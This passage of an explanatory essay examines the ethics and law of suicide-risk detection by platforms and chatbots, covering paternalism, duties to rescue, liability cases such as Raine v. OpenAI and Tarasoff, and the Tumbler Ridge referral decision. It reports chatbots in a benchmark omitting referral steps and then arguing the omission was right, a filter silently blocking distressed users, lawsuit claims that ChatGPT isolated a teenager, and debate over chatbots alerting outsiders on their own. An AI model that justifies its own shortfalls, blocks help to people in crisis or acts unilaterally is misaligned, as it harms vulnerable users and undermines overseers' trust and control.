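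Asking teenagers a similar question before notifying their parents would catch some false alarms, such as the old poem in Connecticut, and would let the girl explain that her father was the problem. Some teenagers would lie to prevent the alert, so a reviewer could not treat a denial as proof of safety. A day's delay could also be too long for someone who had described an immediate plan.

Sending the notice to someone other than the parent would make the biggest difference. When a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the platform could ask them to agree on a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, who would receive the notice if the teenager said that home was unsafe. If the parent refused, the teenager would be no better off than now. If the conversation described abuse, a reviewer could contact child protection services instead of the parent.

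A counsellor is a safer choice if the school limits the consequences of an alert. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* describes a hypothetical tool for predicting suicide risk whose results would go only to school counsellors, who would approach the student discreetly and could overrule the software. The school could not put the result in the student's official record or use it for discipline. FPF (2021), a privacy think tank, adds that schools need enough mental health support and a response plan before they start monitoring.

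Few school counsellors are on duty at two in the morning, and districts often rely on the police to check on students at that hour. If a student is in immediate danger then, a parent and the emergency services may be the only people who can reach them in time.

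## When may a platform intervene without consent?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

Mill thought others could hold a man back from crossing an unsafe bridge only if the danger was certain. If the bridge might collapse, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him but not stop him. Mill made exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

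In Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, a helpline notice is like warning the man, and a police visit is like seizing him. A flag rarely makes the danger certain, so Mill's rule would usually permit only the notice. However, he makes an exception for people too agitated to reflect, which may permit more when someone is in a suicidal crisis. The man on the bridge doesn't know it is unsafe and would turn back if he did, whereas a suicidal person may know exactly what will happen and want it. Anyone who applies Mill's reasoning to suicide therefore has to show that a crisis can undermine a choice as ignorance does.

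### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is motivated only by the aim of benefiting or protecting them.

A helpline notice that the user can dismiss hardly interferes with anyone's liberty, although the scanning behind it may intrude on privacy. An alert through ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is not paternalistic if the user consented to it and still consents. Sending police to someone who has refused help meets all three conditions for paternalism.

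The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two forms of paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a person's choice is not informed or voluntary enough to count as their own. Hard paternalism sometimes allows it even when the choice is fully informed and voluntary. A soft paternalist would stop the man on the bridge to find out whether he knew about the danger. If he knew and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would let him go, but a hard paternalist might keep holding him.

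Feinberg took the soft view of paternalism. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that preventing harm people voluntarily do to themselves is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition, but that preventing harm from a less than voluntary choice always is. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes an earlier version in which Feinberg also allowed temporary intervention to establish whether a choice is voluntary. This addition matters for platforms because they almost never know whether a user's choice is voluntary. But Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, favoured a reading of Mill on which even suicide is permissible if the person truly chooses it and it does not directly affect anyone else's interests.

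### The argument for a brief interruption

A soft paternalist can defend intervention in a suicidal crisis as follows:

1. Many suicidal crises are brief and impair the person's judgement.
2. A short interruption gives the person a chance to choose again with a clearer mind.
3. Stopping someone from acting on impaired judgement does not override a choice that is truly their own.
4. A short interruption therefore respects the person's autonomy, even if they have not consented to it.

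Good evidence supports the first premise, at least as a claim about many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide describes research finding that the suicidal impulse is often sudden and passes by itself. Many suicidal people are also torn and hope someone will step in. The philosopher Richard Brandt observed that depression makes people focus on present suffering and misjudge how likely things are to improve.

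The link between suicidal thoughts and mental illness is weaker evidence of impaired judgement than it first appears. The philosopher Michael Cholbi cites estimates that 70 to 95 per cent of suicidal people have a mental illness, but suicidal thoughts are one of the diagnostic criteria for depression, so part of the link is a matter of definition. Many people with depression can make their own decisions. Someone who feels isolated or feels like a burden may be right about their situation, so the belief alone does not prove that their reasoning has failed. The wish to die does not prove it either, because, as Feinberg noted, rational people can have desires that other rational people find unreasonable.

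The second premise depends on what the interruption involves. Its defenders point out that death is final, whereas an interruption only delays a person who rationally wants to die. It therefore seems better to delay someone who has thought it through than to ignore someone who is confused. The encyclopedia calls this the "err on the side of life" approach, and adds that any coercion should be proportionate to how serious the person's intention seems.

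This comparison assumes that the person is about to attempt suicide. In the worked example, only about 12 per cent of flags correctly identified even signs of planning. Without a police visit, most of the people flagged would have had an ordinary evening. Intervening can also cause irreversible harm, as it did when police shot John Albers.

Cholbi raises a broader objection in the Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025). He attacks the assumption that anyone who wants to hold back from preventing a suicide bears the burden of proof. For the sake of argument, he accepts that paternalism can be justified in principle, but says that it has to pass three tests:

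- The person must be likely to attempt suicide without the intervention.
- The intervention must work, and must work better than one the person would accept.
- It must improve the person's life as a whole, not merely lengthen it.

Cholbi quotes a researcher who compared the accuracy of experts' predictions to a coin flip. The algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed did better than that, but most of their flags were still wrong, so inaccurate prediction remains an objection to intervening without consent.

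Cholbi cites a meta-analysis of more than 1,100 trials in which the most common treatments did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. Homan and colleagues had a more encouraging result, with fewer attempts after brief help, but that help was largely short courses of therapy and supportive contacts, so we can infer little from their review about police visits. Cholbi also says that voluntary measures appear to work better than compulsory ones. That may be true, but people who accept help may be less determined to die, which would make voluntary help look better than it is.

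On the third test, Cholbi points out that involuntary hospitalisation can make people less employable, weaken their social ties and leave them with trauma and a sense of stigma. In the Pennsylvania study of borderline admissions, being admitted nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose, which strengthens this point.

These objections are much weaker against a phone call than against a forced hospital stay, because a counsellor's call interrupts a person for only a few minutes and they are free to hang up. The argument from brief crises therefore best supports mild responses, though these can largely be justified without it.

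### When the wish is settled

The third premise depends on what it means to respect someone's autonomy. In *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, Cholbi argues that it means respecting a person's ability to pursue the aims they have rationally chosen. On this view, others may interfere when an illness or similar condition distorts someone's reasoning so badly that they are about to defeat their own aims, but not because they think the aims are wrong or because a clear-headed person has made an ordinary mistake.

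On this view, people may usually intervene to stop a suicide because distorted reasoning is common and the harm is severe, irreversible and imminent. Online, the harm is often not imminent. A person who searches for information about suicide or writes about despair may be in no immediate danger, so the argument for stopping an attempt does not fully apply when a platform intervenes this early.

The view also protects a person whose wish to die is clear-headed and settled. It does not matter whether their illness is terminal, or whether most people would understand the decision. In *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, Susan Kennedy and Erick Jose Ramirez give the example of a terminally ill patient who judges that a shorter life would be better than a longer one. They suggest four questions for deciding whether a suicidal post deserves this respect:

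- Can others understand the writer's reasons?
- Does the writer have a realistic picture of their life?
- Is the writer lucid?
- Does the wish fit the writer's own values?

A classifier can't answer these questions from a post. Kennedy and Ramirez add that Facebook deliberately based its system on features of the content rather than the user, to protect privacy. That choice also removed information a reviewer would need to distinguish a settled wish from a passing crisis.

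Kennedy and Ramirez go further and argue that algorithmic prevention is largely unethical because it imposes one culture's view of suicide on users everywhere. They cite a survey in which students in South Korea tended to think that suicide is predictable but that people have no right to prevent it. The argument works well against compulsory measures but poorly against helpline notices, which Kennedy and Ramirez say also assume that suicidal desires are irrational. A company can offer someone a phone number without assuming this, and a terminally ill user can close the notice.

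A soft paternalist could reply that responders stop the person only long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary, and step aside if it is. But this requires someone to assess the choice and be willing to act on the result, and a platform that calls the police has no control over either. In Pennsylvania, as described earlier, a doctor may hold someone for up to five days without court approval, and few emergency services would leave a person who calmly confirmed that they meant to die. A company may therefore justify its intervention on soft-paternalist grounds but hand the user to institutions that practise hard paternalism.

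People who no longer have any goals create the opposite difficulty. In 1793 Maria von Herbert wrote to Immanuel Kant that she felt so empty that nothing attracted her any longer. Cholbi calls this state "suicidal nihilism". When people despair of reaching their goals, others can still protect those goals, but someone in von Herbert's state has none left to protect. Cholbi concludes that his account does not permit interference here, although these are among the people others most want to save. Justifying it would require assuming that life is worth continuing whether or not the person sees anything in it.

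Dworkin describes a different justification, which could cover such cases. Since we all know that we could become depressed, we might agree in advance to short interventions that establish whether we are ill and try to help. Cholbi rejects this reasoning because he thinks interference must be justifiable to the actual person, not to an imaginary, more rational version of them. The agreement would also depend on what people knew. Many might accept a visit from a friend prompted by a flag but refuse one from armed officers after learning how often flags are wrong. Instead of guessing, a platform can ask its users while they are well which interventions they would accept.

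### Critics who reject all coercion

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz held that everyone has a right not to have others interfere with their suicide, whatever their state of mind. One defence of such a right is that people own their bodies and may dispose of them as they wish. Philosophers have questioned whether a person can own their body as they own a watch, since owner and property seem to be the same thing. Even if they can, property rights are limited when exercising them harms others.

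An unqualified right would also require a nurse to stand by while a delirious patient did something fatal, even if the patient, once stopped, would be horrified an hour later to learn what they had nearly done. Few people would accept this, and it is hard to see what value the nurse would be respecting.

Trans Lifeline opposes coercion because of people's experiences of it, not because of the right Szasz invokes. A critic can accept that intervention is sometimes justified in theory and still believe that police and hospitals do so much harm that a crisis service should never call them without consent. Better responders would weaken this objection but not Szasz's.

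### When does rescue become a duty?

So far the question has been whether a platform may intervene. Some people believe that it must, because it can see danger that nobody else sees. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, authors of a standard textbook on medical ethics, give five conditions for a duty to rescue a stranger:

1. The stranger is at risk of serious loss or damage to life, health or another basic interest.
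2. The rescuer's action is needed to prevent it, alone or together with what others do.
3. The action will probably succeed.
4. It would not expose the rescuer to significant risks, costs or burdens.
5. The expected benefit to the stranger outweighs whatever the rescuer is likely to lose.

When all five conditions hold, the rescuer has a duty unless another moral reason outweighs it. *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence* (Halsband and Heinrichs, 2022) applies the conditions to two invented cases and then to Facebook.

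In the first, Alice is crossing a deserted bridge when she sees Bob standing on the wrong side of the railing. She talks to him, persuades him to come back and takes him to a psychiatric hospital. All five conditions hold. Bob's life is in danger, nobody else is there, talking may well work, and the burden on Alice is small. Halsband and Heinrichs add that the case would be harder if Bob repeatedly and credibly said he did not want her help.

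In the second case, Dave runs a company that maintains bridges and monitors them with cameras. He sees Carol climb over a railing. Halsband and Heinrichs think Dave must call the rescue services, as any citizen should. In their view, he doesn't have to watch the bridges for people in danger or keep a rescue team ready, because that would ask too much of a private firm. If he could make his cameras more useful just by changing their angle, it might be reasonable to expect him to do so. If the task needed a new camera system, the state should provide it, and Dave might have to let the state mount it on his equipment.

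Halsband and Heinrichs argue that Facebook must alert the authorities when it learns of an emergency, but has no duty to search for people at risk. Facebook has presented its work as helping friends look after one another, and friends do owe each other more than strangers do. Halsband and Heinrichs reply that friendship involves shared activities and direct contact, which a network of millions of people cannot provide.

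The argument from cost is the weakest part of this reasoning. Facebook already runs software over its users' posts for other purposes, so searching for suicidal posts may be more like redirecting an existing system than installing a new one. The company had also built and paid for its detector before anyone asked whether it was obliged to.

A better reason to doubt a duty to search is that nobody has shown that searching works. The third condition requires that the action will probably prevent the harm, but the largest platforms have published no outcome data. Such a duty could arise later if good trials showed that contact after a flag prevented suicide attempts at a reasonable cost.

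The five conditions also leave out the people whom a search harms by mistake. Alice affects only Bob, so comparing his benefit with the burden on her makes sense. But a platform that finds 1,350 people with signs of planning also flags 9,985 others, and the fifth condition does not count harm to them or to the people the platform tries to rescue. Beauchamp and Childress cover such harms under a separate principle, so using the five conditions alone would make a duty to search look stronger than it is.

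### Do platforms add to the risk?

Dave did nothing to put Carol on the bridge, but Halsband and Heinrichs accept that a platform might have a special duty to help if using it made some young people suicidal. They argue that the evidence does not establish that platform use has this effect. Researchers have linked suicidal thoughts to "problematic" use of social media but not to use in general, and other factors, such as poor sleep and cyberbullying, might explain the link. Some people also find support online.

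Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021), in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, read similar evidence less favourably to the companies. They note that much cyberbullying takes place on social media and that being bullied is a well-established risk factor for suicidal behaviour. This undermines part of the other argument, because if classmates torment a girl on a platform and she becomes suicidal, the bullying is one way the platform may have contributed rather than a competing explanation. The same would be true of poor sleep if the app kept her awake.

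A company can also contribute to a particular person's danger even if social media does no harm on average. If its software recommends self-harm material to a vulnerable teenager, the company is more like someone who left a gap in the railing than like Dave. A chatbot is even less like Dave's camera, because it takes part in the conversation and may influence what the person does next.

Having contributed to the danger does not entitle a company to scan everyone and call the police. Its most direct duty is to stop contributing, for instance by changing what it recommends. It may also owe more help to people it has harmed, but that help still has to work and respect their wishes. Whether a court would hold the company liable is a separate question.

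### Who is entitled to help?

Halsband and Heinrichs resist the conclusion that a platform is being generous if it searches for at-risk users without a duty to do so. In a changed version of their second case, Dave installs a much better camera system at his own expense, has staff watch the screens day and night, and goes to the bridge himself instead of calling the emergency services. He means well, but he is not trained for the work. He also learns something that most survivors of a suicide attempt want few others to know, and no professional rules stop him from repeating it.

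A person can therefore want to help, and be able to, without being the right person to do it. Halsband and Heinrichs borrow two constraints that Beauchamp and Childress place on paternalism in medicine: there must be no morally better alternative, and the method must restrict autonomy as little as possible. From these they derive conditions for companies like Facebook:

- **Outside evaluation.** Independent experts should check how well the software works, how it compares with established questionnaires, and whether it is less accurate for some groups. The company need not publish its code, since drug makers also submit confidential information to regulators.
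- **Confidentiality.** Reviewers should be bound by rules like those for health and rescue workers, and the company should not pass on what they learn without authorisation.
- **Public oversight.** The state should set the rules and make sure that companies follow them. Public officials could also work alongside company staff, though Halsband and Heinrichs acknowledge that this might intrude too far into a private business.

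They also suggest that users should explicitly accept that Facebook may contact the emergency services. They think that governments have a duty to make responsible detection possible, and that the EU's restrictions amounted to an unhelpful all-or-nothing choice.

The call for outside evaluation is the most convincing of these conditions, because without it nobody can tell whether a less intrusive method would do as well. Yet Halsband and Heinrichs themselves say there is "probably" no better alternative to detection. They wrote before Trusted Contact existed, and they do not compare detection with offering helplines to every user. They also assume that many suicide attempts result from illness and are not autonomous. That may be true of many people but not of the person whose case a reviewer is assessing.

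Public oversight could reassure some users and frighten others. An undocumented migrant, or someone the police have mistreated, might prefer that a company, rather than an official, knew about their despair. Confidentiality rules would help only if they also limited what the authorities could do with the information. None of the three conditions determines what responders do when they arrive.

Halsband and Heinrichs cite Laacke and colleagues (2021), who propose a concept of "health-related digital autonomy" for software that detects depression from social media. Traditional medical ethics assumes that the patient has come to a doctor, but such software can label people as depressed who have never sought a diagnosis. Their autonomy is at stake before anyone proposes a treatment, because they may not want a company to draw conclusions about their mental health.

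Health services already have professional duties of confidentiality, yet some of their own researchers want further safeguards. McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018), in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty*, recommend letting patients who are able to decide opt out of AI monitoring for suicide risk, even if this complicates the system. They also want hospitals to set up multidisciplinary oversight panels and to record where the software succeeds and fails. But they accept that a clinician may break confidentiality to protect a patient in imminent danger. A social network has no clinical relationship with its users, so it can hardly justify weaker safeguards than a hospital.

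### Platforms as fiduciaries

Celedonia and colleagues, like Marks, suggest that the law could make platforms fiduciaries, with a duty to put their users' interests first. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has suggested treating platforms as "information fiduciaries" because they collect so much information about people who can't easily check how the platforms use it.

In suicide detection, a duty of care might require a company to have a competent third party test its software for safety and accuracy. Duties of loyalty and confidentiality could stop it from using or sharing the results for profit. Celedonia and colleagues would add ethical review and informed consent, as in medical research. They compare the company with a teacher, who must report signs that a child is in danger but should not treat the child's illness. They think Facebook has gone beyond reporting and begun to act like a mental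 health provider.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain in 2019 that the idea of a fiduciary relationship was "intuitive" and matched how the company saw itself. But he asked who would decide, legally or as a matter of policy, what is in people's best interest.

A fiduciary rule requiring a company to serve its users' interests would prevent it from selling a list of suicidal people to advertisers. But the rule does not establish whether calling the police against someone's wishes serves that person's interests, and paternalists and their critics disagree about this. Confidentiality does not settle the question either, since doctors may break it when they believe patients are a danger to themselves. However, doctors generally have to accept a competent patient's refusal of treatment. If lawmakers applied the fiduciary model to platforms,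 they would need to include that restraint along with the duty to help.

### May a chatbot contact someone itself?

In the systems described so far, the company decides whether to alert anyone, usually after a person reviews the case. A chatbot that can send emails or make calls for its user could in principle contact a relative or call an ambulance on its own.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the chatbot should think and behave, requires it to point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has given other instructions. But under the constitution, Claude should for now essentially rule out reporting serious human wrongdoing to outside parties without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that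 society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, barred them from adopting aims of their own, such as enforcing laws or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example.

These passages concern wrongdoing, so they do not directly settle what a model should do about a user in danger, but Anthropic's reasons apply to that case too. A model has only what the user has written to go on, and may mistake a scene from a novel for a plan. If many copies of the same model tend to misread the same kind of message, they could send responders to many homes before anyone noticed. A model acting alone would also fail the conditions that Halsband and Heinrichs set for human reviewers, unless someone had evaluated its decisions and made it subject to confidentiality rules.

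With Trusted Contact, the model warns the user, but trained staff decide whether to send the alert. This is slower than letting the model act, and the delay matters most when someone describes an attempt in progress and then stops replying. Like the man on Mill's bridge, that person has no time left for a warning. A company could give the model a faster way to reach a human reviewer, who could then call for help. It could also let users authorise the model in advance to call a particular person in such an emergency. The call would then not be paternalistic unless the user had since changed their mind.

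## Who is responsible for a missed case?

A company can miss a user at risk by never looking for signs of danger, by looking and not seeing them, or by seeing them and not acting. Different people could have prevented each failure. A company that never looked may find it easier to defend itself in court than one whose software flagged the user, so platforms may have a legal incentive not to look.

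### Not looking and not seeing

Young and Garett (2018), in *Ethical Issues in Addressing Social Media Posts About Suicidal Intentions*, describe finding a suicidal student by accident. They were collecting the tweets of 197 first-year students for a study of sleep and activity. One student's repeated messages to members of a pop group made them curious enough to read further, and they found six tweets expressing suicidal thoughts and severe depression.

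The researchers had no plan for this. University policy barred student psychological services from viewing the tweets, and its staff could not find the student, who had used a pseudonym. The researchers eventually found the student's legal name on a consent form and connected the student with help.

Without the pop group, the six tweets would have gone unread in the researchers' own data. Young and Garett leave open whether having access to such data obliges researchers to monitor it, but they recommend that every study of this kind have a plan for suicidal posts and a clinician on call. This is manageable in a study of 197 students who have signed consent forms, but much harder on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

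Companies that do look for at-risk users still miss some, especially those who only hint at their distress. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that in tests by the company Mpathic, chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app company's website, mentions a consumer health chatbot that showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts.

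A platform can miss an at-risk user without anyone having been careless. Even with the generous accuracy assumed in the worked example, the detector misses 150 of the 1,500 people with signs of planning. A company is more clearly at fault if it could easily have discovered a weakness and never checked. The untrained language model found 2 per cent of suicidal posts when its instructions were in Dutch, so a company that launched it in the Netherlands without testing it there would be a good example.

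### Does a flag create a duty to act?

American law imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger, even where morality may require it. Courts do impose a duty on people who helped create the danger and on those with a special relationship to the person at risk, as a hospital has to its patient. They disagree about how much it matters whether someone knew of the danger.

In *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that a university must take reasonable steps to protect a student if it actually knows that the student has recently attempted suicide or stated a plan or intention to do so. The court did not require staff to search for students at risk. California's Supreme Court was more reluctant to impose a duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which a young man's parents sued the pastors who had counselled him before he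 died by suicide. It held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional, and that knowing of a danger does not by itself create a special relationship.

If courts applied the Massachusetts reasoning to platforms, a company might be legally safer with its detector switched off. A company that scans messages and finds most of its suicidal users would face a lawsuit whenever it handled a flag badly. If a company with just as many suicidal users didn't scan, nobody could prove that it knew about them.

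A similar problem arose in American internet law in 1995, when a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. A service that moderated nothing had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress removed this penalty for moderating in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove material in good faith.

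A company could also scan but leave the flags unread. Its responsibility is then better judged by what a careful company would have done with the same scores. One weak flag may deserve no attention, but strong flags on the same account for weeks should reach a person. If every score counted as knowledge, the company in the worked example would learn of 11,335 supposed emergencies a week for every million users, most of them false. Counting only what a human has read would let a company stay ignorant by employing too few readers.

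Lawmakers could remove companies' incentive not to look for at-risk users by requiring them to look or by protecting those that look in good faith from liability. A requirement would extend scanning to more private conversations, putting privacy and candour at risk. Protection would avoid this, but if too broad, it would excuse companies that collected flags and ignored them. It should therefore cover honest misjudgements but not a failure to review the most serious flagged cases.

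### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Their *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

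A confidence score estimates whether a message contains self-harm content, not whether its writer will attempt suicide. By the family's own figures, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50 per cent or lower. But a reviewer would not have needed to rely on any single message, because hundreds of flags on one teenager's account, some with very high scores, are much stronger evidence than the isolated flags in the worked example.

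OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it called the death a tragedy but said that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

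Both sides' figures could be accurate, in which case the dispute is about whether repeating a suggestion counts as acting when the danger continues. OpenAI introduced notices to parents only in September 2025, so a reviewer who read Adam's messages that spring could not have sent one. If that was a failure, the people who decided what the product could do were mainly responsible.

Besides accusing OpenAI of failing to step in, the family alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from people who could have supported him and that OpenAI relaxed its safeguards in the months before his death. TIME (2025) reported that the family amended its complaint in October 2025 to allege intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. These claims matter legally because a company that helped create a danger cannot rely on the rule that strangers have no duty to rescue one another.

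The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT cases that one judge would handle together. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In the newest, the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son asked whether to kill himself.

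A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone suing over a service normally has to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a survey of the legal theories in such cases, notes that courts have typically taken that view of software. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

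Swift (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could continue for years. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, with many claims resembling those that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

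### When a chatbot notices distress but does not refer

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues), published in October 2026, measured how often 25 chatbots recognise a crisis but leave out part of the help. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 simulated conversations and a checklist of what a good reply to each should contain. A panel of three language models, whose judgements the researchers had compared with clinicians', then marked the chatbots' replies.

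The chatbots met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 of the scored conversations. In 35.3 per cent of these, the reply left out at least one specified step towards help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The best chatbot left out a step in 15.9 per cent of the crises it recognised and the worst in 69.6 per cent.

Far fewer than a third of users in crisis would have received no referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5 per cent offered some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier reply. The remaining 5.5 per cent would amount to about 2 in 100 of all the recognised crises. Most of the failures were incomplete or generic advice.

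The chatbots did not do noticeably better as the danger grew. Average scores were 70 per cent for users planning to harm themselves and 72 per cent for users already acting. One model returned nothing in 7.5 per cent of conversations because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34 per cent of the conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but less than 1 per cent of those about planning suicide.

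Rein and colleagues also showed 22 of the chatbots their own replies beside replies that met a criterion theirs had missed. The chatbots could usually identify the reply that met the criterion when told what it was, but otherwise they preferred their own. In 39 per cent of their explanations about missing referrals, they argued that leaving out the step was right. That may sometimes be true, for instance if a user has already refused a helpline. But companies can't leave the choice to chance, and at least one chatbot already does much better, so a company whose chatbot omits these steps cannot easily blame the limits of the technology.

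The scores are a less reliable measure of good care. Longer replies met more criteria, and the top-ranked chatbot, which wrote the longest replies, would fall to seventh if the scores were adjusted for length. All the users were fictional, so nobody knows whether a higher score would have led more people to get help.

Even a correct referral may not be enough. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. She had confided in ChatGPT for months, in a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how serious things were. ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her parents chose not to sue.

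Holly Wilcox, a suicide researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained person. A company can't guarantee that the user will accept one, but it can offer one that takes less effort than calling a phone number, for example by directly opening a chat with a counsellor.

### How many people would it take to review the flags?

A human reviewer can often correct the software, but only if they read the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

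NPR calculates that if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, more than 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, OpenAI would need about 5,600 full-time reviewers even with a detector that made no mistakes. With the imperfect detector in the worked example, it would need more than 42,000.

A company can act responsibly without reading every case. It can rank flags by urgency, have the chatbot ask further questions first, and show helplines without any review. But executives decide how many reviewers to hire and how many cases each one must handle. If a reviewer opens an urgent conversation two days late because thousands of others were ahead of it, the reviewer is the wrong person to blame.

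### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented case of a company seeing danger and not reporting it involved danger to other people, so it does not show how OpenAI handles suicide risk.

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Management decided against it and closed the account.

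On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local school. About two dozen others were injured, and the shooter also died.

OpenAI said the account had not met its threshold for contacting police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It also said it weighed privacy and wanted to avoid the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a user and their family. The midnight visit to the family in Connecticut showed that this concern is reasonable.

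The requirement that a threat be "imminent" was probably a major reason nobody called the police. The attack came eight months after the flag, so nobody could have called it imminent in June 2025, even if the threat was credible. A threshold that requires both will exclude any serious plan that develops slowly. It also leaves reviewers to choose between calling the police and closing the account, when a case like this might need something in between, such as asking a police threat-assessment team for advice.

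Closing the account did not remove the danger either. The shooter opened another, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released the shooter's name. A ban may stop someone from using a chatbot to plan violence, but it also means the company can no longer see what that person is writing.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the changes in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company now consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider a referral. Under the new rules, it would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. She wrote that the company began revising its criteria several months earlier, so some of these changes predate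 the shooting.

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school did so in September. The new plaintiffs allege that the safety team judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the team. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and denied that public relations played any part (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

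OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so it seems to report threats readily now. But as Rijo points out, the company did not disclose which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned specific people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without these details, we can't tell whether the referrals prevented attacks or only frightened families.

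One case that OpenAI linked to as evidence of success shows how hard it is to judge even a single referral. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which could have changed how investigators read them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates or referral numbers by country.

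### Is a platform like a therapist?

The best-known duty to act on a threat made in confidence comes from a killing in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

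Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the California Supreme Court ruled in their favour on the question of duty. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them, telling the police or taking other steps. The duty also applies to a therapist who should have recognised the danger by the standards of the profession. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against victims who can reasonably be identified. Other states vary in whether they require therapists to warn or only allow it.

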